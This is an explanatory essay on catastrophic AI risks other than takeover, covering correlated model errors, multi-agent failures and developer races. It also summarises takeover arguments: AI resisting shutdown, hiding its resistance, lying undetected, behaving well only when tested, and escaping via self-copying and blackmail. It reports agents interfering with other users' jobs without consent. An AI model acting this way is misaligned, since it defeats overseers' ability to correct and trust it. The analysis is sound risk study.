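# Catastrophic Failures of Advanced AI Other Than AI Takeover, and How to Classify Them

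## What counts as a catastrophe, and why AI takeover became the standard case

Philosophers and computer scientists have studied for decades how advanced artificial intelligence could cause harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. The scenario they have studied most is AI takeover, also called takeover by domination, in which one or more AI systems gain control over humanity against its will. Other scenarios could end as badly without a takeover. A small group of people could use AI to seize power for itself, or a single fault could spread through systems on which millions of lives depend. The distinction matters when deciding what to do, because a government that made its AI systems perfectly obedient would prevent takeover but would do nothing to stop a dictator from using those systems.

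### Catastrophe and existential catastrophe

The word "catastrophe" has no agreed threshold. A review article, *Extinction of the human species*, describes global catastrophic risks as events or outcomes that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide, and notes that the term lacks a single crisp definition. Laws and company policies set different thresholds. In all these uses, the harm reaches a civilisation and not just a town or an industry.

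"Existential catastrophe" is a narrower term because the harm must be permanent. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorted risks by how many people they reach and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is a personal and endurable loss, while a fatal crash is personal and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom calls a risk existential if it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or drastically and permanently reduce its potential. He classes a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, as endurable because humanity could eventually recover from either. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, also requires permanence, describing the loss of our potential as getting locked into a bad set of futures.

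Philosophers still argue over the details of the definition. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks, among other things, whether it should be based on lost potential or on a fall in expected value (the value of possible futures, weighted by their probabilities). Suppose a war leaves humanity with a one in a hundred chance of ever rebuilding, and humanity then rebuilds. The war was an existential catastrophe if we judge it by expected value on the day it ended, but not if we judge it by the final outcome.

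On either reading, an existential catastrophe differs from an ordinary one in more than the number of victims. A pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors' long-run prospects intact. Conversely, *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a lasting totalitarian regime could conceivably come to power with little bloodshed or economic damage.

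### The argument for takeover

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out a leading version of the case for worrying about takeover in six premises about the years up to 2070. The five steps below condense that argument.

1. Developers will be able to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which confer power (scientific research, military strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power over people would do for those plans. They will also have strong incentives to build them.
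2. Some of these systems will have aims that differ from the ones people meant them to have.
3. Power is useful for almost any aim, so some of these systems will seek it.
4. Human efforts at correction will fail.
5. Humanity will permanently lose control over its future, and this will be an existential catastrophe.

The second step draws on the way developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward for certain results and learns to produce more of them, so someone has to specify which results to reward, and can specify the wrong ones. In one experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick. The system stood the red brick on its end. Even with a sound reward, a system can learn the wrong aim. An agent that learned to open chests with keys came to value the keys themselves,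 and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes both cases. It rejects the takeover argument but grants that this sort of misalignment, a mismatch between a system's aims and human wishes, is real.

The third step is called instrumental convergence. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a system far beyond human ability, that is given a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked in the process. It does this because it can use the matter, not out of malice. Much the same reasoning applies to being switched off. In his chapter on AI, Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system would resist shutdown because it earns no reward while off, and would hide its resistance from people until they could no longer interfere.

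The fourth step sets takeover apart from ordinary engineering disasters. Carlsmith observes that nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread. A power-seeking agent would be trying, and might be better at it than the people trying to stop it. Weaker systems will probably misbehave first, which would give some warning, but the obvious fixes may hide the problem. If developers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies that nobody detects. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some systems will know whether they are in training or in real use, which a system would need to know to behave well only when tested. Competition makes matters worse because a firm or an army that gives up a useful but suspect system may fall behind a rival that keeps it.

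In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an excerpt from the book in the magazine Nautilus, Ord sketched one way a program without a body could seize power. The system hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, takes over millions more machines, steals money through them, and pays or blackmails people to do what it cannot do itself. Human criminals have already done all of this. The last stage, going from the power of a large criminal network to power over the world, is the speculative one. The argument also doesn't depend on a single dominant machine. Many AI systems could compete with one another and still leave people with no say, just as chimpanzees have no say in a world that no single human institution rules.

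*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, by Bales, separates several meanings of "loss of control" in the fifth step. AI systems might dominate people, directing their actions without any right to. They might deprive people of the means to build decent lives. Or humanity as a species might lose its influence over where civilisation goes, which Bales calls disenfranchisement. Most writers on takeover fear disenfranchisement, though everyone could, at least in principle, still live comfortably under it.

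The argument seems weakest between the third step and the fifth. Even if power would help an agent reach its goals, it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power, let alone to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad gives the example of robbing a bank. The money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank given the chance to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and about fairness. The takeover argument therefore requires AI systems to be severely misaligned, but the known examples of misalignment are small and mostly come from simple systems. As an informal test, Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

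That test is weaker evidence than the bank example. It shows that the model knows what people want, which is already a premise of the takeover argument. Ord argues that the system would recognise that its aims conflict with ours, and that the unsolved problem is how to make it respond by changing its aims instead of outmanoeuvring us. We would expect a polite refusal from either a well-meaning system or a deceptive one. The logical gap remains, though, and the burden of proof is on those who think training will produce such extreme aims. Bales, who takes takeover seriously enough to analyse it at length, guesses that AI systems will not seek power insatiably.

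Despite this gap, the argument got most of the early attention, partly because of its age. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, traces the worry from the novelist Samuel Butler, who wrote in 1863 of machines dominating humanity, through the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950 to Bostrom's work after 2000. For nearly all of that time there were no advanced AI systems to examine. A philosopher could develop an argument that holds for almost any aim without knowing how the machines would work, but explaining how AI might unsettle a banking system or a nuclear stand-off required details that nobody had. Kasirzadeh also suggests that the discussion grew up around reinforcement learning, which is usually described as an agent acting on its environment. Someone who starts from that picture will naturally ask what the agent might do, and may never ask about markets or parliaments.

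The focus on existential catastrophe also helped make takeover the standard case. To treat a war or a technical collapse as existential, one has to explain why humanity would never recover. In a takeover, the explanation is part of the scenario, since an agent that holds power and wants to keep it will work to prevent recovery. Ord concentrates on takeover as the most plausible existential risk from AI, but notes that experts disagree about which threat is the greatest and names two others, deliberate misuse and a gradual process in which people hand over more and more power. Carlsmith also describes takeover as one version of the worry among others.

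Takeover may also have become the standard case because it makes a good story. Bostrom warned in 2002 of a "good-story bias", a tendency to overrate scenarios that would make good films, such as an invasion of monsters or robot warriors. This bias tells us nothing about whether takeover is likely, but it is a reason to check that duller scenarios have received enough attention. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, describes takeover as relatively well explored in the academic literature and other paths to catastrophe as comparatively neglected.

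### Outcomes, pathways and hazards

The standard lists of existential catastrophes don't give takeover this prominence. Bostrom's 2002 paper divided them into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers, and in 2013 Bostrom revised the four classes and gave them plainer names. The revised classes depend on whether humanity reaches technological maturity, roughly the point at which it can do nearly everything that technology could ever allow. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses for good. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity, but in a form that wastes most of what was possible and that nobody can put right. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape, but later developments destroy its prospects.

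Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three classes by the kind of world they lock in: one without humans (extinction), one without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), and one whose civilisation is intact but stuck in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia).

Both sets of classes leave out takeover because they sort outcomes, and takeover is a way of reaching one. An outcome is the state of the world at the end, described apart from its cause. A pathway is the sequence of steps that leads there. A hazard is a potential source of harm from which a pathway can start, such as a dangerous capability, a faulty system or a race between firms. Everyday talk of "risk" doesn't separate the three. Kasirzadeh finds that writers use the word for an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the harm. As a result, "takeover is a risk" and "poor testing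 is a risk" can seem to name the same kind of thing.

Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how one hazard can lead to different outcomes. A superintelligence with badly chosen goals may annihilate humanity in pursuing them, and the outcome is then extinction. Or it may take over and spend the future on those goals, leaving an advanced civilisation that realises very little of what was possible, an outcome called flawed realisation. Bostrom therefore lists the badly programmed superintelligence twice, once among the "bangs" and once among the "shrieks". Flawed realisation can also come about without an AI takeover, if a superintelligence works exactly as its owners wish and the owners are a small group who use it to impose their own narrow values on the world permanently.

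Conversely, takeover could lead to different outcomes. Ord says that it need not involve extinction and, with luck, could leave a good or decent future, though a permanent dystopia is just as possible. People disagree about whether failures that look different all eventually turn into takeover, and a list of outcomes cannot resolve that disagreement.

Four more terms describe how a pathway begins or what goes wrong along it. The first three follow a division that Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe proposed in 2019 and that Bales adopts, with "systemic" in place of "structural".

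- Misuse is harm that a person intends and uses AI to bring about, as when a terrorist group gets a language model's help in making a biological weapon.
- An accident is harm that nobody intended and that arises from the failure of a system or of its operation, as when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.
- Structural risk is harm that arises from the incentives and interactions of many actors, and that nobody can trace to one actor's malice or one system's fault.
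- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system.

Definitions of loss of control vary considerably. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, found that some require only the loss of reliable direction or oversight, while others require that there be no clear path to regaining control. On the looser definition, loss of control can be brief and fall far short of takeover. For example, a trading program is out of control if its owners cannot stop it for the hour it takes to run out of money and halt, but it never has power over anyone.

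## Accidents in systems that depend on AI

A fault in an AI system becomes a disaster only if its effects spread. A trading program that malfunctions and empties its owners' account harms only its owners. In a disaster, the error spreads to other systems that act on the faulty output or draw on the same resources, and the safeguards (a backup, an automatic limit, a person watching a screen) fail or act too late. People then lose something they need, such as their savings, electricity or medical care. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws similar chains from hazard to event to consequence, and sets the threshold of catastrophe at roughly several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global social and political order. The accidents described below fall far short of that threshold, which leaves open whether the same steps could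 lead to something much larger.

### Normal accidents and the flash crash

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known theory of how small faults grow into large accidents. The theory rests on two features of a system, interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see, or cannot understand in time. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little room to intervene. In a system with both features, failures that would be harmless separately can combine faster than operators can respond. Perrow called the result a normal accident. Such accidents need not be frequent, but Perrow thought that a system with both features would eventually have one, whatever its operators did.

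The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010 followed this pattern. US share prices fell by more than 5% within minutes and then rebounded. In a joint preliminary review, the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) found no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism, Compliance Week reported. They published their main findings that September, and the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) collects the documents. The programs involved were crude by today's standards, so the crash is a precedent for AI accidents rather than an example of one.

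At 2.32 pm in New York, on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the volume that the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The order was otherwise ordinary, and the fault lay in this instruction, which the program followed correctly. In systems-theoretic hazard analysis, an engineering method, harm can arise even when every component works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to AI.

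A feedback loop then sped up the selling. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and resold them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, while adding only about 200 to their own holdings, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This raised the volume without bringing in new buyers, and the selling program was set to sell faster when volume rose. The fall also spread to the stock market. Between 2.41 and 2.44 the futures dropped about 3%, and traders who profit from price gaps between markets bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which pushed a large share fund down by the same amount.

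Somebody will usually buy when prices fall, which gives markets an informal safeguard. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* recounts that many of those traders withdrew that afternoon, and with so few buyers left, some securities changed hands at absurd prices. An automatic safeguard did work. The futures exchange paused trading for five seconds, which was long enough to stop one program's output from feeding into the next program's input, and prices began to recover soon afterwards. During the 23 minutes of the rebound, longer-term buyers bought more than 110,000 contracts net, over twelve times their usual amount for that time of day, while longer-term sellers also sold more than 110,000.

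Daly's *The Telltale Trade* attributes the crash to one badly timed trade rather than to systemic causes. That explains only the first step. Had there been no circular trading, no link to the share market and no shortage of buyers, the losses from a clumsy order would have fallen mostly on the seller.

Perrow concluded from the theory that people should not build complex and tightly coupled systems whose accidents would be extremely serious. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept the two features but think the conclusion too pessimistic. They argue that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, which means adding spare parts and backup devices. They agree that redundancy can backfire. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi reactor in Michigan broke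 off and stopped coolant from reaching the core, which partly melted. But designers can also remove complexity or loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic control divides the sky into sectors, limits what passes between them and keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake before it matters.

Dulac and colleagues seem to have the stronger argument, since a built-in pause stopped the flash crash. Their remedy would probably be slower and more expensive, though. Companies often couple systems tightly to save time and money, and they connect AI systems directly to one another, without a person in between, for the same reason.

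### Failures with a common cause

Even when redundancy adds no complexity, it can fail if the spare has the same flaw as the part it replaces. Suppose ten electricity companies each run their network with an AI system, and each system has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is 0.01^10, or 10^-20, which is too small to need planning for.

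But the ten companies may have bought the same model, rented the same data centres or installed the same update. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several systems fail together because they share a component or a flaw. A simple way to estimate the danger is the beta-factor model. Let p be the chance that any one operator fails in a year, and let β (beta) be the fraction of those failures that come from a shared cause. Each operator's risk then has two parts, βp from shared causes and (1 − β)p from its own. The whole group fails if the shared cause strikes, or if all n operators happen to fail separately:

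P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The formula is approximate because it ignores the small overlap between the two cases. If p is 1% and β is 0.1, the first term is 0.001 and the second is about 3.5 × 10^-21. The chance that all ten companies fail together rises from 10^-20 to about 0.001, a factor of 10^17.

The second term is nearly zero, so the number of companies hardly matters. The probability that all of them fail together would be about 1.08 in a thousand with two companies and 1.00 in a thousand with ten. With ten companies, cutting β from a tenth to a hundredth would make joint failure ten times rarer.

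The model crudely assumes that a shared cause takes down every operator at once, whereas a bad update may reach only some of them. The tenth is only an example value, and the important quantity is the actual size of β for AI systems.

### How far language models share their errors

The closest evidence comes from tests of whether different language models get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Accurate models were also more alike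 in their errors than weak ones, even across companies, so models' errors may not become more independent as the models improve.

Later studies found the same pattern in quite different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about future events. The errors of any two models had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.

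Taking a vote among several models is a weaker safeguard when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. The panel carried about as much information as 2.18 independent voters, according to the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges (nine) and φ is the average correlation between their errors (0.391). The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. All nine models were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

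Kohli's numbers also allow a rough estimate of β. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and all of them were wrong 5.1% of the time. With these figures, the beta-factor formula gives a β of about 0.16, somewhat above the 0.1 assumed for the electricity companies. This estimate is unreliable, because wrong answers about sentences differ from power cuts and the formula was designed for rare failures, but it suggests that 0.1 was not an absurdly high guess.

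A regulator who checked AI suppliers two at a time could also underestimate the chance that all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of competition mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of them. A statistical model fitted to the correlation of every pair predicted only 2.3%, apparently because some problems defeat the whole group in a way that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal. The 5.2% represents only 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

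Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim, which matters when one model is meant to check the other. They read the models' judgements from their internal activity as well as from their answers. With one of their two methods of reading that activity, the correlation of errors fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, this share rose slightly. A lower correlation may barely reduce the share because two models that are each often wrong will sometimes both be wrong by chance, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

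*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that "defence in depth", the practice of stacking several imperfect safeguards, relies on the layers failing under different conditions. If one AI system writes the control software, a second reviews it and a third monitors it as it runs, a blind spot they share lets the first make an error that the other two miss.

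Some of the measured overlap comes from the tests rather than from similarities between the models. Two models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they have nothing in common, and *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions can change drastically with the choice of baseline. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models chose the same wrong answer to one question, and traced such agreement to flaws in the test. Kohli tried to allow for difficulty, but it explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel and nine independent voters, or about 14% with a finer division of the items. The cause of the overlap may not matter much to a power company. If a rare weather pattern is hard for every model, all the networks fail on the same day whether or not the models have a common ancestor.

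Backups can still be useful when they share errors. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The researchers ran 48 programs on a million test cases, and two or more programs failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. But when the researchers grouped the programs in threes and used the majority answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, and about two thirds of the trios made no errors.

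Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, which tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have allowed, and under 30% when one model had written all five. A second system is therefore still worth having, but multiplying the two systems' failure probabilities as if they were independent underestimates the chance that both fail.

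### Failures among interacting agents

AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools and little supervision, can also fail because of how they interact. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides these failures into three types. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but get in each other's way. In conflict, their goals differ and the clash leaves everyone worse off. In collusion, they cooperate when people need them not to, for example when rival shops' pricing programs together keep prices high.

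AI agents can fail to coordinate simply because they are alike. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), agents choosing between roads received the same warning. They reacted in the same way and collectively lost time, although they never communicated. Of 240 human participants, 129 averaged under an hour, but no agent did. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents had nine jobs to send to two places, one with room for six and the other for two. In one set of 24 runs, after the agents had seen the same record of an earlier success, every group sent every job to the larger place and finished six when it could have finished eight. Each choice was sensible on its own, as was each trader's decision to step back from the market in 2010.

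A team can also neglect safety when every member has the same goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same model, using five Anthropic models. In the first task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of the cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers chose these numbers so that no program could meet both targets, then measured which instruction the agents favored. Each team had one manager, which divided the work, and eight coders, which each wrote a part. The researchers repeated most set-ups about 30 times.

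With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A second task was to write a program that recommends news articles, with a tradeoff between getting more views and spreading less misinformation. Teams did worse than the single agent on this task too, by 3 points with Mythos Preview and by 12 to 17 points with the other models. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single agent, or even from the same team's results on a different task.

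Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, as when bystanders each assume that somebody else will call for help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it would miss patients, or fix the problem once they had noticed it. In a statistical analysis across the models, these three behaviours explained 84% of the gap, but they explained much less in the news task. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was to have the manager write down what safety required of the whole system and put one agent in charge of it, with authority to change anyone's work.

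When the same model worked alone, it usually chose to save the patients. Dividing the work among a team changed that choice, though no one had decided that costs should come first. This weakens the objection that the teams did nothing wrong because they had two instructions they could not both follow and gave more weight to the second. The study covers only one company's models, so it doesn't show how general the effect is.

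Conflicts arise when agents work for different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in four settings where users share something scarce: a computing budget, a full clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for adding code before a deadline. They compared one agent serving everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Agents could exchange messages in some teams but not in others. They tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba.

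Teams did worse than single agents in all four settings. In the computing-budget setting, a single agent running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for a team that could talk and 7% for a silent team. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for one OpenAI model and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. Agents running OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while those running Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so what one user sees as conflict may improve the overall result.

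In the clinic, the calendar was full, so giving an urgent patient an appointment meant moving someone else's. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, one OpenAI model succeeded with 93% of patients as a single agent and 57% as a team. For most models, teams that had shared notes but sent no messages did at least as well as teams that sent messages. Missing information did not explain every failure. In these cases, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end for 80% of the patients whom Opus 5 teams left without an appointment.

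Simple instructions fixed much of this. Telling the agents to book urgent patients the same day, act on secondhand information and finish the booking before ending the call raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the single agent's 84%. In the group orders, agents often paid before reading a message they had already received, and a rule that blocked payment until they had read it made many failed runs succeed. These fixes took little effort, but someone had to be in charge of the whole system to make them. Paliskara and colleagues note that nobody may be in charge where the agents of many different people happen to meet.

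Neither study tested collusion. Collusion increases the risk of accidents mainly by weakening oversight, since an agent that covers up for another no longer works as a check on it. Honest agents can also fail to object to each other's errors. Gorbett and colleagues' pairs of models accepted the same false claims without colluding, so a person relying on one model to object to the other would have heard no objection, just as if the models had colluded.

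### How large such an accident could get

Nobody died in these experiments, and the flash crash was over in less than an hour. A sceptic can reasonably reply that this is typical of accidents, because nobody is trying to prolong the harm. Most accidents stay within one company or region, the damage is visible, and people then fix the cause. After the flash crash, US authorities introduced a trial of circuit breakers, which halt trading when a price moves too far, and proposed a single record of all orders. On this view, AI accidents will be like air crashes, which are terrible for those involved but lead to changes that make later flights safer.

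The reply is strong for faults that people notice, can stop and can work around during repairs, but it is weaker when any of these conditions is missing. People may not notice a shared error, because every system they could check the answer against gives the same one. A stock exchange can stop for five seconds, or for a day, but an intensive-care ward or an electricity grid cannot. The size of the disaster probably depends most on the third condition, whether somebody can do the work some other way in the meantime.

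An ordinary software failure gives an idea of the scale. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The company withdrew the update within 90 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. The update reached customers in many industries at once, so they all needed their separate backup plans on the same morning. The disruption stayed bearable largely because staff could still write boarding passes and patient notes on paper.

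Falling back on manual operation requires people who know the job, records they can read and equipment they can work by hand. A company that replaces its dispatchers with AI saves money by no longer employing them. It could perhaps rehire them in the first year. After ten years, they will have retired or moved on, nobody will have trained successors, and the workload may have grown beyond what people can handle. The company's managers may not notice that they have lost this fallback, because the better the AI works, the less often anyone has to work without it.

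Whether such a failure is an inconvenience or a catastrophe depends on how long repairs take and how long reserves last. For example, a common flaw could disable all the AI systems that order and route a country's food. If shops held three days of stock and engineers restored the systems in one day, people would complain about empty shelves, but they would go hungry if repairs took three weeks and no one could run the deliveries by hand. Engineers also need electricity, fuel and working payments to make the repairs, and these may have failed too. An accident of this kind could approach the threshold of several million deaths, but only if a shared flaw disabled a vital service that was slow to repair and had no manual fallback.

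Each of these is plausible, but the combination is much less likely than any one of them. If a country had fifty vital services, each with the same one-in-a-thousand chance per year of losing all its operators as the ten electricity companies in the earlier example, and the services failed independently, the chance that at least one would lose all its operators would be about 5% in a given year and about 39% over a decade. Most of these failures would be short. The numbers are invented, but they show why a risk of total failure that looks negligible for any one service may not be negligible for a country.

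How widely AI is used only weakly indicates how close critical services are to depending on it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, but most of them could manage for a week without a chatbot. It would matter more if a few hundred grid controllers could not do their jobs for an hour without AI. There is little evidence about that kind of dependence, and the case for very large accidents rests more on companies' incentives than on any service that has already lost its manual fallback.

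Dulac and colleagues observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. Similarly, a regulator could require hospitals and grid operators to practise working without AI for a day, or to hold larger reserves, without knowing which fault will occur. These measures cost money every year and seem pointless until they are needed, so competing firms may not adopt them voluntarily.

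An accident of this kind would very probably not be an existential catastrophe. Even after a terrible collapse of services, survivors could relearn the manual work and rebuild, and no adversary would be trying to stop them, as there would be in a takeover. The main exception is an accident that sets off something worse, such as a false alarm that starts a nuclear war.

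## Competition between developers and states, and escalation to war

A false alarm is much more likely to start a war between governments that already expect to fight. Competition can create that expectation, and it can also push AI developers to take risks that none of them would take without rivals. Each party may act reasonably given what it expects the others to do, but together they may still cause a disaster that nobody wanted. In Zwetsloot and Dafoe's classification, this is a structural risk.

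### A model of racing developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this idea mathematically. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu), and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' precautions.

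A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. When µ is large, the skill gaps between teams are usually too wide to close by skipping precautions.

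The model assumes that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/µ. The cost is a more dangerous AI in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which comes to ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

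s = µ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is then 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en.

When µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams give s = 1, and nobody cuts corners. With five teams, s falls to 0.4 and the probability of disaster is 60%. This is because each team expects to win only one race in five, so it suffers the consequences of its own carelessness less often, while cutting corners improves its chances of winning as much as before. If enmity (e) falls to 0.5, the risk with five teams drops to 20%.

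More surprisingly, knowledge makes this race more dangerous. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following probabilities of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team with a capability of 1.8 and one rival chooses a safety level of 0.9 if it knows only its own capability. If it also knows that the rival's capability is 1.5, it chooses 0.3, because any more caution would let the rival overtake it by dropping all precautions. The effect of adding teams varies. When capability matters a great deal and teams know only their own, extra teams lower the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team rarely beats a large field.

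Nobody has measured µ or e, so the percentages illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity, choose once, and know exactly how much danger they are adding. They cannot make agreements, and no government can step in. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although in reality a company might struggle to sell an AI system that it cannot control. It doesn't specify the disaster, which could be an accident or an AI takeover.

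### Later models and an experiment with people

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three, so each gets the full benefit of going faster but bears only part of the danger. In the model, the companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule, set for their joint benefit, would extend this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the strength of competition to fit that speed. The model therefore estimates how much a rule would help if companies were racing that fast, but it is not evidence that they are.

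In this model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties or limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects the audits to reduce the danger somewhat but not to slow the race, since each company would still gain as much from speeding up.

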